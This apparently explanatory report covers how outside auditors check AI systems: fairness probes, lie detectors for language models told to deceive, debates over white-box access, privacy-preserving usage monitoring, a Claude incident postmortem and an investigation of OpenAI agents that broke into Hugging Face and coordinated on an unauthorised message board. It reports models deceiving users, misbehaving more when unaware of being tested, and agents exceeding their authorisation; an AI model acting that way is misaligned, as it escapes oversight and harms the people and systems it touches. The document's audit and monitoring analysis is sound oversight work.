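The fairness gap here is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as its approval rates for men's and women's loan applications. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, building large gaps into some of them. The probes estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries.

For all but the smaller probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where 0.01 is one percentage point of the gap. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. If a model approves about half the applicants in each group, a simple comparison has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 50 applicants per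 group and about 3 with 500 (own arithmetic). An auditor with this task should therefore ask for more queries before asking to see the model's internals.

#### Detecting manipulated answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input from the one the auditor submitted and reports that answer instead. A lender might hide how its model treats one applicant by entering another's details. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and, for each substitute, chose the closest input that reversed the prediction while leaving the model about equally confident.

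They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because the word "approved" is the same for every applicant who receives it. On average, adding the model's score raised the result by 0.08, then adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Probes with full access therefore averaged about 0.69 (own arithmetic), including those with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

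Goyal and colleagues point out that faking several layers consistently is harder for a developer than changing one answer. An auditor who can't see any layers can instead send the same question through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers, though Goyal and colleagues didn't test this. This works only if the developer can't tell which account is hers and the model gives reasonably consistent answers.

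#### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models: versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, and some had hidden instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

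The table shows the average results with and without access to the hidden layer nearest the output. The last column converts each result into the share of lies an auditor would catch while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest replies. The conversion is rough because it assumes that the suspicion scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width.

| What the probe had | AUROC | Lies caught (own arithmetic) |
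|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no hidden layer | about 0.73 | 7% |
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 72% |

Access to one hidden layer thus helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and results differed between models. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers.

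The researchers then tested the same probes on three kinds of lies the probes hadn't been trained on. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. In the third, a model contradicted its usual description of itself. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. By the same rough conversion, the share of lies an auditor caught would fall from 83 per cent to 4 per cent (own arithmetic).

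On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that was following an instruction to lie. That would be useless for finding a model that lies for some other reason, the case auditors worry about most. Auditors who use such a detector should therefore say which kinds of lies they tested it on, and a low count of detected lies is weak evidence of honesty in situations those tests didn't cover.

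#### How far the results apply

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data. The third used real language models, but the researchers trained the probes on benchmark examples in which models were told to lie, not on lies that arose in use. They also had the correct answers for training, which an auditor of a new model usually lacks. The study didn't measure the value of weights, training data, internal documents or interviews, so it doesn't show how much access a full company audit needs.

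It does cast doubt on Charnock and colleagues' general claim that different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutable. They give the example of a backdoor, which is very hard to find from outputs even with complete information about the training data. The manipulation task supports their claim, since no number of queries could replace access to the model's internals. For the fairness gap, however, queries provided almost all the information needed. Whether more data can make up for less access therefore depends on the claim the auditor is checking.

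### The argument over deep access

The case for looking inside a model is strongest when it may behave differently under test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that outputs alone can mislead an auditor in such cases. When researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't make such edits.

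A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it suspects a test. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found that the model's text mentioned possibly being in a test 0.8 per cent of the time, while its internal states suggested unspoken awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. This would include any tool the company uses to suppress the model's sense of being in a test.

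Apollo Research would benefit from this access, and Brundage works for AVERI, so their agreement isn't independent support. The lie detection results are another reason for caution, because internal states contained useful information but the probes that read them often failed on unfamiliar lies. A reading of 6.5 per cent could likewise be too high or too low, depending on how well the method transfers to that test. The o3 experiment, however, changed what the model did, so its result doesn't depend on interpreting internal states.

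Developers worry that an outsider with deep access could leak or steal trade secrets that took years of research to develop. Even modest access carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use the probabilities behind a model's replies to work out details of its design, such as its size. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally pass knowledge between them.

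Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out which kinds of access are most dangerous. Their taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, including developers and evaluators, with support from Google. It considered seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of how the developer built it;
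- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safety rules;
- accidental leaks;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after the evaluation ends.

The taskforce used expert judgement, not measured frequencies, to rate each type of access as a high, medium or low contributor to these risks and to the harm that someone could do with the model's abilities. It rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, because a malicious user could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Sending queries was among the safest types of access, but the taskforce still rated it high for bypassing safety rules, and a competitor could use millions of replies to train a copy of the model.

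Most of Hurel and colleagues' real examples didn't involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That shows weights can leak when outsiders receive them, but it provides little evidence about evaluators who work on the developer's own servers.

Under the taskforce's proposed protections, outsiders wouldn't normally take anything away. Auditors would see only what their task requires, use logins that expire automatically, and work in secure environments that prevent them from exporting data. Contracts would require them to destroy data and report breaches. Most of these measures are standard in computer security.

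Hurel and colleagues want developers to review auditors' query patterns for signs of theft, but Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the company from observing the tests, because it could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Encrypted hardware that keeps each side's material from the other might satisfy both. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with tools from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

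The findings on lie detection suggest that some audits could work with less than full access to the model. If one hidden layer provides nearly all the benefit, a developer could let the auditor read that layer's internal states through an interface and keep the weights on its own servers. The RUSI taskforce puts reading internal states and reading weights in the same category, although the states alone should reveal much less.

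Apollo Research's request is harder to meet because suppressing a model's awareness of a test means changing its internal states, which falls into the taskforce's most dangerous category. The developer could reduce the danger by making the change itself and letting the auditor only test the modified model. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had made the change properly, or check by running tests with and without the change.

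### How long an audit remains valid

An audit describes one version of a system on one date. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation before release, so the version the public gets may differ from the one the evaluator tested. After release, the developer may change the system without updating the model, by adding a tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' questions to a different model.

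Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how quickly each part of a company changes. A yearly or half-yearly audit may be enough for management and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident should lead to a separate review, and automatic monitoring should cover settings that can change from day to day.

Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, and it requires an audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.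 The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

These auditors will check whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. An auditor could find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was weak.

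A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. If a company releases a new model every two months, an auditor who examines one a year leaves five unexamined. Developers in Illinois must also publish a report before they release a new or substantially changed model, but they write these reports themselves.

Brundage and colleagues note that auditors have not agreed how substantial a change must be to require a new AI audit, whereas financial auditors have established rules about which sums matter. They suggest that each certificate should name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and the changes that would require a new review. For the clinic's medicines assistant, those changes should include a new model or the addition of web search, since either could change the doses it recommends, but not a new colour scheme.

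The clinic can also test for changes that the vendor doesn't mention. Suppose the audit found that 0.1 per cent of answers were dangerous, and the clinic now asks 300 realistic questions after every update. If the rate has risen to 1 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one answer will be dangerous. But this will also happen 26 per cent of the time if nothing has changed. Waiting for two dangerous answers before acting would reduce these false alarms to about 4 per cent, but would miss a rise to 1 per cent one time in five (own arithmetic). A new sample of 300 questions is much cheaper than an audit, so the clinic could run one after the first dangerous answer and call the auditor back only if it finds another.

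## Monitoring real use while protecting users' privacy

The 300 questions that the clinic asks its medicines assistant after each update show only whether it has become worse at answering those questions. If nurses start asking about doses for premature babies, which nobody thought to test, the clinic will find out only by looking at real use. Monitoring uses the prompts people actually send, so it can measure how often the assistant fails in real use and show when that rate changes. But those prompts may include things that users would never have typed if they had expected a person to read them.

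Real use can differ a lot from what testers expect. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers studied the company's usage data. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the Claude conversations it studied, especially when they wanted legal or financial guidance. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI minor tasks and keep consequential ones for themselves, so a tester who relied on it would have written too few questions about consequential tasks.

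### Who can monitor a system

A developer can analyse conversations from all its users, along with records of which model version and server produced each reply. It also knows when its engineers changed the system. But it rarely learns what happened after a conversation, such as whether a nurse gave the recommended dose.

A business customer has far fewer conversations but can compare them with results. For some uses, it may also be the only possible source of information. Anthropic left its business customers' conversations out of the pilot, so the findings don't cover how companies use Claude.

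Outsiders can send a system the same questions repeatedly, or study conversations that users have agreed to share. WildChat, a public collection of such conversations, has been useful to many researchers, but Anthropic says that public collections lean towards casual use. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and more conversations that tested the model's limits in LMSYS-1M-Chat, another public collection. People who share their conversations may not be typical users, so a failure rate measured on those conversations may not apply to other users.

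### From logs to an alarm

Whoever monitors a system must first define what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. ProPublica and the developer drew opposite conclusions from the same data because they defined fairness differently.

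Suppose a hospital group takes a random sample of 10,000 AI answers from its logs each month and counts those that recommend more than the maximum dose. Software removes names, patient numbers and other identifying details, but a rare disease and a small town may still be enough to identify a patient. Removing too much detail would prevent reviewers from judging the answers. For example, they need to know a child's weight to tell whether a dose is safe. Replacing the exact weight with a narrow range is a reasonable compromise.

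A language model then classifies the answers. If it makes mistakes as often as the clinic's LLM judge did, and 10 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous, it will flag about 9 of those and 100 safe ones. A pharmacist can read these 109 answers and discard the false alarms.

She also needs to know how many dangerous answers the judge missed. If she read 300 unflagged answers and found none that were dangerous, she would know only that fewer than 1 per cent of unflagged answers were dangerous, so the judge could still have missed almost 100. Giving the judge 100 answers already known to be dangerous is more efficient. If it flags 90, its true detection rate is probably between 83 and 94 per cent, so 9 confirmed cases suggest about 10 in the sample. This works only if the known cases are as hard to spot as those in the sample. Even then, with so few cases, the true rate of dangerous answers could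 be between about 0.05 and 0.19 per cent (own arithmetic).

The last step is to choose a threshold for the alarm. If the group usually confirms 9 cases a month and sets the threshold at 17, it will get a false alarm about once every 90 months. If the failure rate doubles, the alarm has a 62 per cent chance of going off in the first month and an 86 per cent chance of going off within two. If the rate rises tenfold, 17 cases will accumulate in less than six days (own arithmetic). The group should therefore sample every day and keep a running count instead of waiting for the end of the month. This causes no extra false alarms, because the count can't fall during the month.

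### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

A hospital can let a pharmacist read 109 answers, but a developer with millions of users would face strong objections if its staff read a similar share of users' conversations. To address this, Anthropic built Clio, which uses language models to read the conversations instead.

In Clio, one model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers. Another model reads a selection from each group and writes a title and short description, again without private details. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions and the size of each group.

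The method costs only $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94 per cent of them in the right category. When they checked a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the descriptions that analysts would see.

Clio can also find problems that nobody was looking for. It revealed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have shown. Anthropic then banned the accounts.

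#### Opening the data to outsiders

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In the 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups received descriptions and totals, but not the conversations.

This made mistakes hard to catch. Anthropic's staff usually revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading groupings when applied to real Claude traffic.

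Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains one cause. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, however minor. The descriptions also tend to exaggerate, and may call agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using the size of these groups to measure how common a harm is. It recommends fixed categories for that purpose, including one for conversations with nothing notable. The hospital could use Insights to help decide what the judge should look for, but not to replace the estimate of the failure rate.

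#### What a minimum group size hides

A minimum group size protects the privacy of people with unusual problems, but it also hides rare failures. With a minimum of 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, a failure that occurs less than once in 5,000 conversations won't appear as its own group. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. If the minimum were 500, a failure would have to occur at least once in 500 conversations to appear (own arithmetic).

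Readers can sometimes work out a hidden number anyway. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent of users showed low frustration and 29 per cent medium, so the one remaining user must have been highly frustrated. The company doesn't count this as a breach unless it leads to information about an identifiable person.

#### Two tests of the privacy protections

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They couldn't, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

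In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) reached a less reassuring result by attacking their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat, and assumed the attacker could add conversations to the data. An attacker who knew only a target's age, gender and one symptom could recover the target's illness in up to 65 per cent of cases. Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often when the data contained more conversations.

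Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The company reveals a sample's dates only after the study, and the attacker's conversations would have to be selected from an enormous number of others. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn enough about a study to attempt the attack.

The Imperial team worked only from the published results, so its failure to identify anyone is weak evidence about what an attacker who can add conversations could learn. But the 65 per cent figure comes from a laboratory test that favoured the attacker, so it isn't an estimate of the risk to a Claude user. Kairouz also works at Google and helped to develop a rival to Clio.

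### Adding noise to the results

The rival is Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, designed to provide differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much the published results can depend on any one conversation. If x and x′ are two sets of data that differ by one conversation, and M is the analysis, then for any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

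When δ is zero, e^ε is the largest possible likelihood ratio between a given conversation being in the data and not being in it, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other conversation, and it doesn't rely on a language model following instructions.

Urania finds the centres of its groups with a method that adds random noise, and it also adds noise to the group sizes. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the description. That model isn't given any conversations, so it has no private details to reveal.

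The noise removes a lot of information. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. With very weak privacy settings, Urania covered 72 per cent of the topics. With the strongest settings they tried, it covered 8 per cent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The fixed keyword list also limits monitoring, because it may not include a word for a new kind of failure.

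Even those strongest settings allow a total ε of about 5, which means a likelihood ratio of up to 148 (own arithmetic, ignoring δ). Google has since used Urania with a much stricter limit. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a particular conversation was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 51 per cent after reading the results (own arithmetic).

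However, the guarantee covers individual conversations, not everything a person has written. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the limit on the likelihood ratio rises from 1.04 to about 55 (own calculation).

Tucker-Ray and colleagues found roughly 800 groups, with titles such as "Refining Room and Floor Plan Layouts", without looking at any image or prompt. They also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded different kinds of requests, and the number of groups doesn't show how many topics were lost.

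Differential privacy suits large datasets because the noise needed to protect one conversation does not grow with the amount of data. With an ε of 0.04, the usual noise on a single count has a standard deviation of about 35. A developer that counts 1,000 failures in a million conversations would get a useful figure, but the hospital group, with about 10 failures in 10,000 answers, would learn almost nothing (own arithmetic).

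### Computing on data that the evaluator never sees

An outside evaluator may also have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need to see the model's internals or training data. The developer wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, but if it watched the tests, it would also see the questions.

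Evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's servers, so the developer could record everything they send. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Monitoring real use also affects the privacy of a third group, the users, who normally have no part in the agreement between evaluator and developer.

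A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and pass on only the conclusions. This needs no new technology, but everyone has to trust the intermediary, and the developer has to give up some control.

Secure computation reduces the need for trust. One version uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data that even the machine's owner can't read. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration for AI evaluation. The demonstration could run only standard benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, but not its weights.

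In another version, secure multi-party computation, several organisations split their data into pieces that look random, and their computers calculate a joint result from the pieces. The 100 clinics that pooled their checked answers could use it to add up their failures without showing one another their figures. But they could not investigate a surprising total by reading the cases behind it, and it would be hard to catch a clinic that entered false numbers.

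A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would change if anyone altered them. When it reports a test score, it attaches a proof that the model with this fingerprint achieved that score. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't show that the test was good. It also doesn't show that customers get the same model, unless their replies come with proofs too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two existing schemes for private audits assume the developer can see the whole audit, so they protect the model but not the test questions.

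### The three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard monitoring can be even for a company with all the logs. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its replies worse.

| Fault | What went wrong | Known reach | Introduced and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September |
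| Output corruption | The system sometimes gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | A shortcut for finding the likeliest next words sometimes gave completely wrong results | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

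Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors, some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others noticed nothing. By late August, the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation.

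Complaints were a weak signal at first because few requests were misrouted. Suppose users complain about 1 per cent of normal replies and 20 per cent of misrouted ones. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, complaints rise by only 15 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. With 16 per cent misrouted, they quadruple (own arithmetic with assumed complaint rates). Misrouting increased after 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Anthropic saw complaints jump that day but didn't immediately connect them with the change.

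A small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more severely, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

#### Why the company's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures. Its engineers also try the system themselves and release changes to a small group first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A programming benchmark that records only whether the final program works would not detect an error that Claude corrected along the way.

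The third fault also appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround had hidden the fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

#### How privacy controls slowed the diagnosis

Anthropic limits when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits kept the engineers from examining many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the faults. The company doesn't say how much time they lost as a result, and it considers its reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem.

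Clio-style summaries probably wouldn't have helped much, because they group conversations by what they have in common, such as a topic, and a misrouted request could be about anything. Comparing complaint rates between servers would have been more useful, though someone would first have had to suspect the servers. With the rates assumed above, a few hundred ratings from misrouted requests would have been enough to expose the problem without anyone reading a conversation.

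Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems customers use. It also plans to build tools that help engineers investigate complaints while protecting users' privacy, and it still wants people to report bad replies.

### Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Outsiders can check whether a deployed AI service has changed without seeing anyone's conversations. Richter and colleagues, for example, designed a sequential test for regulators that gives the same prompts to the current service and a trusted reference model, then compares their replies.

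In a simple version, a tester could ask for a random number from 1 to 10. Suppose the reference model answers 7 in 60 per cent of cases and a changed model does so in 50 per cent. With about 390 replies from each, the tester would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If only 16 per cent of requests reached the changed model, the share misrouted in Claude's worst hour, she would need about 15,000 replies from each. At the original 0.8 per cent, she would need almost 6 million (own arithmetic).

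Unmistakable symptoms are much easier to find. If 0.8 per cent of English replies contained Thai characters, about 370 requests would give her a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one (own arithmetic). She should send each request in a separate conversation, since a single conversation might stay on one server.

A tester's result also depends on which service she uses. The routing error affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 per cent through Google's. Even if the symptom were unmistakable, a tester using Google's service would have needed at least 750,000 requests for the same 95 per cent chance of encountering it (own arithmetic).

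A statistical difference doesn't show that the model has become worse, or that anyone meant to change it. New instructions from the developer or different hardware could cause one. The tester has to grade the replies to find out whether the change matters. She also needs a reliable reference. With an open model, she can run the published weights herself, but with a closed one she has to save replies before the change.

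Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could give evaluators one version and customers another. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised emissions tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. They suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help honest developers avoid confusion, but outsiders would still have to query the system from ordinary accounts, or eventually use cryptographic proofs, to check that the identifier was correct.

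### How long discovery and disclosure take

The detection delay is the time from an event to its discovery, and the disclosure delay is the time from discovery until others hear about it. The table compares two of the Claude faults with two events from 2026. The delays are our own calculations, given as ranges where only the month is known.

| Event | Began | Developer knew | Others learned | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
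|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error | 5 August 2025 | By 4 September | By 9 September | Up to 30 days | Under two weeks |
| Claude output corruption | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | By 17 September | 8 days | Up to 15 days |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September (the government) | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Gemini intrusions | May 2026 | – | September (confirmation) | 3 to 5 months for both delays together | – |

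In the Medicare case, detection took longer than disclosure, regardless of the exact day in August. Detecting it earlier could therefore have saved more time than telling the government earlier.

An early notice can also be incomplete. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes a notice from 9 September or shortly before, which said that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and had worsened from 29 August. Users did not learn that the share had reached 16 per cent until the postmortem on 17 September. An update of 12 September in Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by another of the faults.

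Both Claude faults affected deployed products, whereas the UK AISI agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026 were in a test. The dates alone don't show whether the OpenAI agent and Gemini were working for customers or being tested. The difference matters when judging a long detection delay, because a developer has to respect users' privacy when it monitors customers' agents but can normally read every log in its own tests.

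## Agreeing on access and publication with the developer

An outside evaluator needs the developer's own records to find out why a fault went unnoticed for months, or whether a misbehaving agent was working for a customer or taking a test. She usually has to negotiate for those records, and the contract she signs affects what the public learns as much as her tests do. If the contract bars her from publishing a serious fault, her finding stays private.

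NPR describes a field without uniform rules, in which developers have more power than evaluators. A developer can turn down a demanding evaluator and invite an easier one. If an evaluator dislikes the terms, its only option is to decline the work, which leaves the public with no outside findings.

### The terms to settle

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation (whom the evaluator can turn to in a dispute). These questions become quite specific in a contract.

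| Term | What to agree | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, events and dates the work covers | The cause lies just outside the agreed period |
| Choice of questions | Who sets them, and whether the evaluator can add more | She can't follow up a surprise |
| Staff interviews | Whom she may speak to, and whether staff may approach her | Nobody on the list knows about the problem |
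| Data | Which records she gets, who selects them, and how she can check that they are complete | She mistakes a favourable selection for the whole |
| Running the model | Which versions she can query, how often, and with which safeguards | She can read what happened but can't test why |
| Payment | Who pays for her time and computing | Readers can't judge her independence |
| Redaction | What the developer may remove, for what reasons, and whether she may say so | Readers mistake a gap for a clean result |
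| Publication date | How long the developer has to comment before she may publish | The report describes a model that nobody uses any more |

One strict term in an agreement can undo the benefit of several generous ones. An evaluator can make only limited use of complete records if she has three days to read them, and frank interviews don't inform the public if she can't publish what she heard.

### The Hugging Face investigation

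OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the investigation that followed shows how such terms work in practice. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, worked at OpenAI's offices, beginning their first visit on 29 July. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

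#### What the investigators could ask

The agreed scope contained seven questions, including the order of events and the agents' reasons for taking part. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes.

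The scope thus left out METR's earlier questions about training and fixes, so the August report is good evidence about what the agents did in one week but weak evidence about whether something similar will happen again. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other on every point.

#### How two days became six

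OpenAI and the investigators had planned a single two-day visit. In their first report to the company, the investigators raised questions about how it had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify these points and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then provided a fuller set of transcripts, which the investigators examined on 15 and 16 August.

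The extra days allowed the investigators to correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, but on the third visit they learned that it usually referred to a particular agent. Under the original plan, they would probably have published the mistake.

The first plan did not guarantee the later visits. METR credits OpenAI with being forthcoming, and the company supplied more than it had to. An evaluator at a less helpful company would have had to publish without the missing records or not publish at all, so it is safer to agree beforehand on how to request them.

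#### How complete the evidence was

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They analysed only agents that had used the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these experiments, so the results don't give a rate of misbehaviour for all the agents.

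METR acknowledges that the datasets lack a small fraction of the relevant activity. An investigator can estimate such a gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for a transcript from the agent that sent each one. If she finds a transcript for 95 of the messages, the datasets probably cover between 89 and 98 per cent of all messages on the board (own arithmetic, Wilson's method). The range should be wider if a few agents wrote many of the 100 messages, because one missing transcript could then account for several of the unmatched messages.

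This kind of check can reveal missing transcripts but not missing messages, since the investigator draws her sample from the messages she already has. The agents in this case also communicated in other ways, including on less important boards. To find out what those other communications contained, she would need to search the developer's systems or rely on the developer to do so.

#### Who read the transcripts

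The transcripts were extremely long. Three people reading them all during six days on site would each have had to finish about 72 a day (own arithmetic). The investigators instead delegated much of the reading to AI agents. They used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which gave them free use of OpenAI's models. That would be about $300 per transcript if all the credits had gone on reading them.

METR says the AI analysts were often unreliable. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and left out important details. The software that sorted the messages was so bad at telling two categories apart that the investigators merged them.

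Such errors affect small counts much more than large ones. If an AI analyst wrongly flagged 3 per cent of 1,300 transcripts, it would add 39 false cases. That would hardly change a finding about half the agents, but if only 65 agents had really done something, the count would rise to about 100 (own arithmetic). Quotations that a researcher has checked against the transcript don't have this problem. The report's checked examples and large proportions are therefore more reliable than its small percentages.

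OpenAI's models presumably did much of the reading, since the company had raised its usage limits to speed up the analysis. A model may overlook the same things in another model's reasoning that it overlooks in its own. Rerunning part of the analysis with another company's model would test this, if the contract allowed the transcripts to leave OpenAI's systems.

#### What OpenAI could remove

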